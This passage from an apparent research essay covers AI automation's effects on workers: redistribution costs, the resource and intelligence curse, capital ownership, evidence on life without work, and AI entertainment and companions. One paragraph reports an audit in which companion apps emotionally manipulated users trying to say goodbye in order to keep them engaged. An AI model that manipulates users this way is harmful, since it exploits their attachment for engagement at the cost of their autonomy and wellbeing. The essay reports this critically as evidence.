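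Bubbles burst because investors want to take their money out and buy something with it. As long as people own the companies, this is a good reason to expect production to serve someone. If software held the shares and always reinvested the profits, nobody would ask for the money back, and the steel and robot companies could continue as long as they had ore and energy. Human ownership also protects only the owners, since an economy that served a few million rich people would have plenty of final consumers and could still leave everyone else with nothing.

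### What it would cost to support everyone

Keeping people's incomes up would cost little relative to output. Suppose automation triples output from 100 to 300 and cuts workers' share of it from 60 to 10 per cent. Their total wages would fall from 60 to 30, and replacing the lost 30 would take 10 per cent of the new output.

| | Before | After automation | With a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 | 300 |
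| Wages | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Transfer to workers | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 270 | 240 |

Total wages halve, from 60 to 30. A transfer of 30, which is 10 per cent of the new output, restores what workers have lost. It takes about 11 per cent of the owners' income and leaves them with six times as much as before. Rich countries already spend a larger share of their output on pensions, benefits and health care, but they pay for much of it by taxing wages and would have to replace that revenue too.

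If output grows by a factor of g while the labour share falls from s₀ to s₁, the transfer needed, as a share of the new output, is

t = s₀/g − s₁

The more output grows, the smaller the share of it that would have to be transferred. The transfer would have to be 30 per cent of output if output rose by only half, but 6 per cent would be enough if output grew tenfold, even if wages disappeared altogether.

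These figures assume that prices stay the same. Suppose workers used to spend 24 of their 60 on housing and energy, and those prices triple. Housing and energy now cost them 72, and they still need 36 for everything else, which makes 108. The transfer rises to 78, or 26 per cent of output. The economy could still afford this, but it would be much harder to win political support for it.

Restoring workers' old income also does not restore their share of the economy. With the 10 per cent transfer, they are as well off as before, but their share of total income has fallen from 60 per cent to 20, which is relative disempowerment. Half of their income now depends on a government decision. Keeping their share at 60 per cent would require a transfer of half of everything produced.

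Kulveit and colleagues warn that this kind of redistribution moves people's dependence from employers to the state. Workers in a dispute with their employer can look for another job, or strike and stop production. People who live on government payments can vote and protest, but they have no work to withhold, the government no longer needs their taxes, and few of them could move to another state that would pay them.

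Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about redistribution, provided democracy lasts. Governments today let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start businesses, and that reason disappears when machines do both. Voters also tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than pay. But owners of capital can move it to countries with lower taxes. An investor with equal holdings in two countries could put all new money into the one with lower taxes. If investments grow by 5 per cent a year, the investor will have twice as much capital there as in the other country after around a decade. At 100 per cent a year, this takes a year at most.

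### The intelligence curse and the evidence from oil

Some governments already receive a large income from sources such as oil and so depend little on their citizens' work and taxes. Political scientists call such countries rentier states. Many oil-rich countries have remained poor or undemocratic, a pattern known as the resource curse.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict that AI will have a similar effect. Governments now pay for schools, roads and reliable courts partly because these make citizens more productive, and productive citizens pay more tax. If most revenue came from AI companies, a government would gain little revenue from educating a child. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to pay for them. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of the average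 rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so its producers have a reason to develop other industries, and a ruler with oil money still needs human officials and soldiers. Neither limit would apply to a state with advanced AI. But Drago told the Limitless Podcast that these incentives do not guarantee that the powerful will neglect everyone else.

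*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001), the best-known statistical test of the resource curse, supports part of the analogy. Ross used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and took account of income, religion, region and each country's earlier political system. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola did in the mid-1990s lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its profits go mostly to private owners, whereas a government can collect money from a mine or an oil well that needs few workers.

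Ross also tested whether low taxes were part of the explanation, since people who pay little tax may demand less say in government. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes were more democratic. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent, so taxation seems to explain only a small part of that effect.

Oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. Researchers can account for this by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, centred their criticism on this problem. Using data going back to 1800, they followed countries over time and found no general tendency for resource wealth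 to hold back democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. As late as 1949, only four countries produced significant amounts of oil per person, and until the 1970s foreign companies took most of the profits outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Before 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of the producers. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with its own past.

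The timing is good evidence for the rentier theory, because oil began to matter politically when rulers gained control of the revenue. For the same reason, the comparison with AI would be weaker if private companies kept most of the profits from AI. Governments would then not control the money as the Saudi state does, and the companies might have more power than the governments that tried to tax them.

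The effect isn't universal either. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries in Latin America had been more democratic on average than their neighbours. One possible reason is that the rich have less to fear from voters when oil can pay for what the voters want, and the same could be true of AI. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The record is more reassuring for established democracies. In his 2001 paper, Ross noted that large oil discoveries had done no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

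Norway is the usual example of escaping the resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen, by Drago and Laine's figures. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and it never depended on oil as much as the Gulf monarchies. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of its economy, compared with 34 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 46 per cent in Kuwait. Norwegians also kept working, paying taxes and serving in the army. Their experience suggests strong institutions can manage a windfall, but it does not show that those institutions would last if the state no longer needed its citizens.

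The Gulf monarchies are closer to the scenario. Their citizens receive public services and often have secure government jobs, but have little say in how they are governed, which is roughly what relative disempowerment would look like. Other dictators have kept the money for themselves. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle controlled the wealth, they fell only from 263 to 109.

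Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats that rulers faced. Where a revolt could bring down the regime, as in Oman, the ruler won support by providing schools and clinics. So people whose work the state hardly needed could still get it to look after them, because they might revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. If they are right, people would lose both the protection that this threat gave Omanis and the protection that workers have elsewhere.

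### Would it help to own the machines?

If income moves from workers to the owners of capital, people could protect themselves by becoming owners. In the earlier example, capital income rises from 40 to 270. If wage earners owned 13 per cent of the capital, their income from it would rise from about 5 to 35, and the increase would replace their lost wages without any transfer from the government.

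Trammell and Patel's figures show how far the United States is from that position. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the shares in public companies, and the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent. Everyone else owns the remaining 7 per cent, including 1 per cent owned by the poorer half of the population. If other capital were distributed in the same way, the bottom 90 per cent would recover about half of their lost wages in the example, and most of that would go to the better-off among them. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Poorer families who do have wealth often hold it in a house, and a house in a city such as Kansas City would be of little use in producing robots.

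Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening without redistribution. Adding machines limits inequality by raising wages, but this stops once machines can replace workers. The people who save most and earn the best returns then pull further ahead every year. Small savers also have trouble buying into the fastest-growing companies, because more of those companies stay private. By their count, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now.

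People in poor countries would have even less protection. Their economies have been catching up by importing equipment for underused workers to operate, and Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop when labour no longer limits production. A country full of robot factories might easily afford a transfer of 10 per cent, but people elsewhere can't vote for it.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks that Trammell and Patel are too quick to assume an economy in which labour earns almost nothing. The share of income that goes to capital could rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop there. For it to reach 100 per cent by accumulation alone, investment would have to stay profitable however many machines there were, but rapid progress in AI quickly makes equipment obsolete. Albrecht argues that while production still needs workers, taxing capital hurts them because it reduces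 investment and leaves them with less equipment to work with.

This is a good reason to be careful about when to tax capital, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about political influence. If capital's share of income rose to 70 per cent, labour's share would fall to 30 per cent, half its current level in the United States, and workers would already have lost much of their bargaining power.

People who own capital might lose out too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Rapid growth creates new kinds of wealth, and people who own the old kinds don't automatically get a share. In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, a member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team argued that AI systems would recognise the new opportunities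 first, so the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero. The aristocrats' example supports only part of this argument. They lost their dominance, but many of their families remained rich, and the people who overtook them were humans who could legally own property. AI systems could acquire capital for themselves only if governments let them own it or could not stop them.

Owners also need courts and police to enforce their claims, so owning shares doesn't free anyone from dependence on the state. Trammell and Patel think people could keep control of the state even when it no longer needed their work. Just as people who stopped doing physical work could stay fit by going to the gym, they suggest, a society without work could find other ways to spread power widely. They think this is possible because power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, as when a disgruntled worker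 threatens to release a virus. The commenter replied that a virus endangers people much more than it endangers a state run by machines, and that a government which feared such attacks would have a reason to want fewer people or to control them more closely.

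## How do people fare when nobody needs their work?

Even if a government replaced every lost wage, people without jobs would lose other things that work provides. A job gives someone an income and an occupation, meaning something to do at set times and usually in company. It can also make them needed, because somebody would be worse off if they stayed at home. People often have some of these without the others. A lottery winner who resigns loses an occupation but keeps an income. A retired woman who minds her grandchildren earns nothing, yet her family depends on her. An office worker whose reports nobody reads has an income and an occupation but isn't needed. The scenario treats the three losses as one, as Turchin and Denkenberger do when they suggest that unemployment would destroy people's sense of self-worth.

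Governments can replace lost wages with payments, and sport, study and clubs can replace much of the activity that work provides. Being needed is harder to replace, because after full automation a machine could do most of what people now do for one another.

### Keynes's dread of leisure

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off within a hundred years. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by feeling superior to others. He thought the relative needs might be endless, but that people could soon meet the absolute ones and turn their energy to other things.

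Keynes thought "with dread" about how people would adjust to a life in which they no longer needed to work. He believed that evolution had fitted them for the struggle to survive, and that they would have to discard the habits of countless generations within a few decades. He expected a general "nervous breakdown" like the one he saw among well-to-do wives, who no longer had to cook, clean and mend but could find nothing more amusing to do. He thought that most of the rich people of his day who had no duties or ties had "failed disastrously" at leisure. He proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, and was confident that people would use their freedom better with practice.

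Incomes in Britain and the United States have since risen about as much as Keynes predicted, but working hours have fallen much less. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his prediction about work "far off the mark". Part of the reason may be the relative needs he described, since people who want to keep up with their neighbours never earn enough. His worry about leisure has therefore not really been tested. His evidence for it was also weak, because the bored wives he cited had lost their household tasks when most careers were closed to them, and may have suffered from exclusion as much as from wealth.

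### Marienthal and the latent functions of work

A better but crueler test of idleness came soon afterwards in Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a single factory. The factory shut during the Great Depression, and most residents lost their jobs. In a study published in 1933, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues examined household budgets and records of how people spent their days, and timed villagers as they walked down the main street.

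The villagers had far more free time and did less with it. They borrowed fewer books from the workers' library, although it had stopped charging for loans. Men walked slowly, stopped often and could hardly say how they had filled the day. Women still had homes to run, on much less money than before, and kept to more of a routine. The women were just as poor as the men, so this difference suggests that the lack of necessary tasks caused some of the harm.

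Other researchers of the period also generally concluded that unemployment made people apathetic rather than politically radical, according to a 1938 review of more than 100 studies cited by Kasy and Lehner (2025) in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. If people without work react this way, a government has less reason to fear that they will revolt. That fear had helped to protect citizens in Oman.

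Jahoda later developed a theory from what she had seen. She argued that a job has latent functions, the things it provides besides pay: a structured day, company, shared purpose, status and regular activity. People have "deep-seated needs" for these, and a job supplies them even to someone who dislikes it, because they have to turn up. A hobby can supply some of them, but a hobbyist doesn't have to turn up. Nothing in the theory requires a wage, though, and a monastery, for example, provides all five without one.

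Surveys support much of this. *The need for work* reports that, in a representative sample of 998 Germans, employees had more structure, contact, shared purpose and activity than unemployed people, students, homemakers or retirees. Even unskilled manual workers had more of these than people without jobs. But employees did not report significantly more status than people outside the labour force, such as retirees. In *A test of Jahoda's latent deprivation model*, Paul, Geithner and Moser (2007) found that people outside the labour force had less of these benefits than workers but more than the unemployed. In their data, lacking these benefits was more closely associated with distress than money trouble was.

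These comparisons are between different people, and someone who is already depressed may find it harder to get a job or join a club. To measure the effect of unemployment itself, researchers need cases in which people lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to their health.

### Layoffs and early deaths

Workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs are in a position much like this. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, studied men in Pennsylvania who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left that employer between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's workforce in the following year was at least 30 per cent below its peak. They compared the displaced men's death records up to 2006 with those of similar men who had not been displaced.

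Sullivan and von Wachter found that men's death rates were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the first year after a layoff, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher 20 years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. The results held when the researchers compared whole firms, including the workers who stayed, so the higher death rates can't be explained just by firms laying off their sickest men.

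Most of these men found other jobs, and the layoffs had no significant long-run effect on how many of them worked, so the deaths don't show that men die without work. But their earnings stayed 15 to 20 per cent lower and became less steady. Sullivan and von Wachter used the relationship between earnings and deaths in the data to calculate that lower pay could explain 50 to 75 per cent of the long-run rise in deaths, and unsteady pay another 20 to 25 per cent. These shares are rough because they rest on correlations, but they suggest that the long-run harm came mostly from lost income, which a government could replace more easily than anything else the men lost.

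European workers usually have public health insurance and often lose less pay when they change jobs. Findings on deaths after layoffs there are mixed. Researchers found extra deaths for up to four years in Sweden and none in Finland. Lost pay may not explain all the harm from losing a job, though, because job loss still harmed men's mental health in Austria, where displaced workers lose little pay.

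### Money without work

People who receive money without working for it mostly keep working. Lotteries provide the cleanest evidence, because chance decides who gets the money. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 200,000 Swedish players and compared people who had the same chance of a large prize but won different amounts (*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*). Golosov, Graber and colleagues studied winners in the United States (*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, 2024).

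*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to a basic income. For three years, two charities paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 per cent. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, believed AI might make some form of basic income necessary.

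Alaska pays its residents a permanent yearly dividend from its oil fund. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared employment there with employment in a weighted mix of other states.

| Study | Money received | Change in work |
|---|---|---|
| Cesarini and colleagues | A prize of 1 million kronor (about $140,000) | Earnings down 5.5 per cent, share of people working down 2 percentage points, hours down 1.3 a week |
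| Golosov and colleagues | Each extra dollar of unearned income | Household earnings down about 50 cents |
| Vivalt and colleagues | $1,000 a month for three years | Labour market participation down 4.1 percentage points, hours down 1 to 2 a week |
| Jones and Marinescu | A yearly dividend ($1,606 in 2019) | No change in employment, part-time work up 1.8 percentage points |

The Swedish effect looks small only because the table compares one year's drop in earnings with the whole prize. Someone who spread $140,000 evenly over 20 to 30 years would have about $4,700 to $7,000 a year to spend. Winners earned about $1,500 a year less, or 22 to 33 cents less for each dollar of prize money spread this way. In the American cash trial, households earned about 28 cents less for every dollar they received. People work somewhat less when they have extra money, but few stop working altogether.

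*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Winners of larger prizes were more satisfied with their lives, by 0.037 standard deviations for every $100,000. This effect was small but did not fade. The researchers could not distinguish the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health from zero. In the American trial, well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group. Vivalt and colleagues found that participants spent most of the hours they no longer worked on leisure, with no measurable increase in childcare, exercise or self-improvement.

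The most hopeful results concern children. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina pays its adult members a share of its casino profits, whether or not they have jobs. In *Parents' incomes and children's outcomes*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues used interviews with children that began before the payments. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year gave children one more year of education by age 21 and cut their chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22 per cent. The researchers thought better parenting was the likely reason. This counts against the fear that free money demoralises a family, but these children still had a practical reason to stay at school, since a qualification could get them a better job.

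### Does the mind retire too?

Retirement is the only form of life without paid work that most people expect and approve of. Pensioners keep an income and their status but lose their daily work, so their mental abilities might show how much the work itself had benefited them.

In *Mental Retirement* (2010), the economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared memory tests of people in their early sixties in the United States, England and 11 other European countries. Because failing memory can itself lead people to retire, they relied on differences in national pension rules, which no individual's memory can affect. People did worse on the tests in countries whose rules encouraged early retirement, and Rohwedder and Willis concluded that retiring early reduces mental ability. This may be because home life is less mentally demanding than work, or because workers who expect to retire soon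 have little reason to keep learning.

Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello found a serious problem with this method. Countries with later pension ages also tended to have older people who had spent longer at school, and schooling improves memory in old age. Once they allowed for schooling, much of the effect disappeared. Norma Coe and colleagues used a different source of chance, the special early-retirement offers that some American employers make. They found no clear harm to white-collar workers and perhaps a benefit to blue-collar workers. Eric Bonsang and colleagues, who followed older Americans over time, still found a decline. The question remains open, but these studies give little support to the idea that minds generally collapse without a job.

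Retirement also shows how much social expectations affect the well-being of people without work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their days hardly changed, since they were already out of work, yet they became considerably more satisfied with their lives. This is probably because pensioners, unlike unemployed people, aren't expected to work.

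### The job guarantee in Marienthal

Ninety years after Jahoda's study, the Austrian employment service tested the reverse in the same place. From October 2020 to March 2024, it guaranteed a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months and lived in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Some people took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, tended public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. The jobs paid at least the minimum wage for the occupation. Nobody refused a job, although participants could have done so without losing their benefits.

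Kasy and Lehner, who evaluated the scheme, sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months earlier. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the first had begun work and the second was still waiting.

Average income was €1,280 a month in the first group and €888 in the second. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines Jahoda's latent functions with freedom from money worries, the first group scored 0.68 and the second 0.57. Much of the improvement came from fewer money worries, but the first group also felt more recognised by others (0.75 against 0.62). The gains in daily structure, company and shared purpose were smaller, and with only about 20 answers in each group, they could have been due to chance. The scheme had no clear effect on anxiety or depression. A year later, participants still scored higher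 on the combined scale than unemployed people in similar towns, and they rated their own social status higher.

The scheme raised income and supplied work together, so Kasy and Lehner cannot say how much each contributed. An experiment they cite, by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, separated the two by giving some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work and others the same amount of money without work. Work improved people's state of mind substantially more than money alone, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is the best direct evidence that work benefits people beyond the income it provides. But the refugees lived in camps with very little else to do, so the work may have been worth more to them than to someone with a garden, a car and a circle of friends.

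### What full automation would change

None of these studies shows what happens when a whole society stops working. The Swedish winners lived in a country where nearly everyone their age had a job, and most of them kept theirs, so their experience is better evidence about the effects of money than about life without work. The Alaskan dividend would not cover two months' rent in many cities. The American payments were larger, but recipients knew they would end after three years, so quitting a good job would have been reckless.

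Shame makes unemployment harder to bear today, and it might fade if nobody had a job. The economist Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt British men less when more people around them were also out of work. Company would also be easier to find, since friends would no longer be at work during the day. In both respects, unemployment today is probably worse than joblessness would be in a rich automated society.

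In the village of Marienthal in the 1930s, apathy spread even though most villagers were out of work together. This is only partial evidence of how people fare when nobody needs their work, because the villagers were also poor and men were still expected to earn a living. Nobody has studied a large population that was out of work, financially secure and free of blame for not working.

Other differences make the evidence too reassuring. A pensioner today can volunteer at a food bank and know that it would be short-handed without them. Retirees also had decades of work to form habits, friendships and a sense of having done their share. People who grew up after full automation would not have had those decades. They might miss work less, since they would never have expected it, or they might never acquire the habits that make long stretches of free time bearable.

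### Can a life without necessary work be good?

These studies leave the question open, and philosophers have tried to settle it by argument. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argues that people should welcome the end of paid work. He thinks jobs are bad for most workers in ways they cannot escape by changing jobs. Employers have power over workers' lives, pay is unequal and insecure, and work spreads into evenings and weekends.

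Danaher is more worried about what machines might take over next. If AI also makes the scientific discoveries and solves the social problems, people's efforts will have little to do with whether the world goes well. People could merge with machines to stay useful, but Danaher prefers that they give up on being useful and pursue goals they set for themselves, as players do in a game.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which technology is so advanced that effort has no practical point even in the hobbies that most people picture when they look forward to leisure. A drug could keep them fit, a robot could grow better roses, and a device could put Italian straight into their brains. Bostrom still thinks such a life could be very good. People could have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and adopt purposes for the sake of having them.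 Their ties to other people and to traditions could also require them to do some things in person. For example, a daughter who wants her father at her wedding will not accept a machine in his place.

Other philosophers think that people need to contribute something to respect themselves. John Rawls held that self-respect depends partly on whether others value what we do, and he later counted the opportunity for meaningful work among the things citizens need for it. Jon Elster argued in the 1980s that if work supports self-esteem because somebody wants the result, a job that the state invents to make a person feel useful will fail to do so once that person knows why it exists.

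The Marienthal scheme is evidence against Elster's objection, because people in guaranteed jobs felt more recognised. But their elderly neighbours needed help, and no machine was providing it. The objection would be much stronger after full automation, because participants and visitors would know that a robot could have refurbished the museum overnight.

Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four things that people get from work besides money: excellence at something, a chance to contribute to society, community and recognition. They think a fair society must care how these are shared out, partly because most people have to work for a living and have little chance to get them elsewhere. That reason would no longer apply if everyone had a secure income and free days. People could, for example, get excellence and community from singing in a choir, and recognition from its audience.

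Contribution is the hardest benefit of work to replace, and people disagree about whether being wanted can take the place of being needed. Being wanted may be enough for self-respect. Friends enjoy each other's company without needing it to survive, and few people think less of a friendship for that reason. But the affection of friends would not restore the bargaining power that people had when employers and governments needed them.

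## Could entertainment and virtual worlds replace ordinary life?

Researchers have so far measured only small effects. Better video games may have shortened young American men's working week by just under an hour, and people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Nobody has found a population that abandoned ordinary life for entertainment, but no population has yet had as much free time as full automation would bring, or entertainment as good as AI might make it.

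### How entertainment could crowd out everything else

The first step is for entertainment to become cheaper relative to other things. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, estimate that after 2008 the price of video games in the United States, adjusted for quality, fell by about 15 per cent a year relative to other consumer prices. At that rate, the relative price would fall by more than three quarters in a decade. Rents may not fall with it, so someone on a modest basic income might be able to afford almost any game but not a room big enough for a dinner party.

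Most of the cost of playing a game is the pay the player could have earned in that time. According to Aguiar and colleagues, Americans aged 21 to 55 spent about $3.65 on equipment and games for every hour of recreational computing, and gave up about $13.40 in after-tax pay. People with no job to go to would not lose that pay.

AI also tailors entertainment to each person. A television writer has to please millions of viewers at once, but software can write a story for one viewer and change it when their attention wanders. It can provide an AI companion too, which is a conversational system that people use as a friend, partner or confidant.

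Companies keep whatever holds people's attention longest. A firm that earns money from advertising can test two versions of an app and drop the one that people close sooner. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to say goodbye. One companion replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment, such tactics made people stay longer. Companies have less reason to prolong conversations when customers pay a flat monthly fee, because each extra hour uses computing power without bringing in more revenue.

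Finally, entertainment displaces activities with delayed rewards. The first fifty hours of learning the violin are unpleasant, while a good game is fun within minutes. Choosing the game over practice on any one evening does little harm, but someone who chooses it every evening never learns the violin.

### Superstimuli and the "Great Temptation"

Some writers think entertainment could become a superstimulus, an artificial stimulus that triggers a natural response more strongly than the thing the response evolved for. The biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues described examples in birds, such as oystercatchers that neglect their own eggs and try to sit on artificial ones far too big for them.

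The evidence in people is less dramatic. In a trial by Kevin Hall and colleagues, 20 adults lived in a clinic and ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for another two. Both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fibre, yet people ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed one. This resembles the effect of a superstimulus, but people may have eaten more partly because soft food is quicker to eat.

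The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller applied the idea to whole civilisations in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006). The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we have met no aliens if intelligent life is common. Miller suggested that aliens "just get addicted to computer games". He argued that evolved minds pursue survival and reproduction indirectly, through cues such as sweet tastes and attractive partners, and that technology gets better at supplying these cues without the benefits they signal. He called this the "Great Temptation" and expected most intelligent species to die out gradually as they gave more time to pleasure and less to their children.

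Miller's evidence is mostly anecdotal. He pointed out that the companies with the most patents in 2005 included IBM, Canon and Intel rather than Boeing or Toyota, but computer chips and photocopiers have many uses besides entertainment. He also expected some families to inherit more self-control, resist the temptation and take over the planet. If so, their descendants could colonise space, and the Fermi paradox would need a different explanation.

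The computer scientist Bill Hibbard was more cheerful. In a passage of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) headed "Really Great Bread and Circuses", he predicted that people would be able to become characters in a film, that this would be very addictive, and that sex robots would be indistinguishable from humans. But he also expected technology to help people resist addiction, and thought scientific discovery would be the deepest entertainment.

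If artificial friendliness worked like the oystercatcher's egg, people should be more attracted to a friendlier AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in Britain in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They altered a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided and claimed to have feelings. About 2,000 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

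People liked the moderately warm version best and became most attached to it, while the warmest put them off. This is evidence against a simple superstimulus, but people's dislike of too much warmth gives them only limited protection, because a company can aim for the level they find most attractive. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were friendlier. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unaltered model to the version people liked best.

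### Video games and young men's work

The best-known evidence that entertainment can draw people away from work concerns American men aged 21 to 30. Between 2004–07 and 2014–17, they increased their recreational computer use, including gaming, by 60 per cent, or 2.7 hours a week, and worked less. Men who enjoyed playing more might have chosen to work less, but men who lost their jobs would also have had more time to play.

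Aguiar and colleagues tried to separate the effect of extra leisure from that of better games and computers, using time diaries in which people record how they spent a day. They first estimated how men divide extra free time by comparing states and industries, some of which the 2008 recession hit much harder than others. When these differences gave young men 1 per cent more leisure, they spent about 2.5 per cent more time on recreational computing. The researchers calculated that extra leisure accounted for 22 points of the 60 per cent increase in young men's recreational computing, and attributed the other 38 to better games and computers.

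They then used an economic model to estimate that this improvement reduced the hours young men wanted to work by 2.2 per cent, or about 50 minutes a week. That is nearly half of the fall in young men's hours over the period, and nearly three-quarters of the difference between their fall and older men's. Other plausible assumptions gave results from 1.5 to 5.2 per cent. They found no effect for older men.

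Kimbrough's *Xboxes and Ex-workers?* (2019) used the same diaries to argue that employers' falling demand for young men was a likelier explanation. He found that as young men played more, they watched less television, so their total leisure time on screens did not grow. The increase in gaming was concentrated among men who lived with their parents. If men had left their jobs to play games, those who had recently left should have shown a marked preference for gaming, but they did not. He suggested that it had become more acceptable for a jobless man in his early twenties to play.

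Aguiar and colleagues partly addressed this in the published version of their paper. If gaming and television were close substitutes, men should play less when there is something good to watch. On days with major televised sport, people watched about 11 minutes more television but did not cut their gaming. This shows that the two don't compete much from day to day, but it doesn't rule out a slow change of habit over ten years.

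The Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work* notes that, in the research, young men without jobs played video games for 2.5 hours a week more than before, but also spent 4.7 hours a week more on education and looking for work. This suggests that they had not given up on ordinary life.

The effect is modest even if Aguiar and colleagues are right, but full automation would give people far more free time than a recession does. Taken literally, their estimate implies that a young man whose leisure doubled would spend more than five times as long gaming (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). Nobody has observed such a large change, and in their model the response weakens as gaming fills more of the day. However, the model leaves out habit and addiction, which could make the effect grow over time.

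Somebody also has to support a man who isn't working. According to Chicago Booth's *Video Killed the Radio Star*, the share of jobless young men who lived with a parent or close relative rose from about 46 per cent in 2000 to 67 per cent in 2015. Their families provided some of the support that a basic income would.

### AI companions and loneliness

Games compete mainly with work and television, but AI companions could also compete with friends. In research that De Freitas reviews, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users, by contrast, felt less close to the AI than to any of the people in their lives.

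Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier, but this could be because lonely people turn to chatbots for company. In the largest early trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned whether each person typed or talked to it, and what kind of topic they discussed. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but the trial could not settle whether heavy use was the cause, because participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum.

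But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial does not show that longer use caused these differences. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but without a group that used no chatbot, we can't tell whether the chatbot was responsible. Participants averaged only about five minutes of use a day, so the trial is weak evidence about people who spend every evening with an AI partner.

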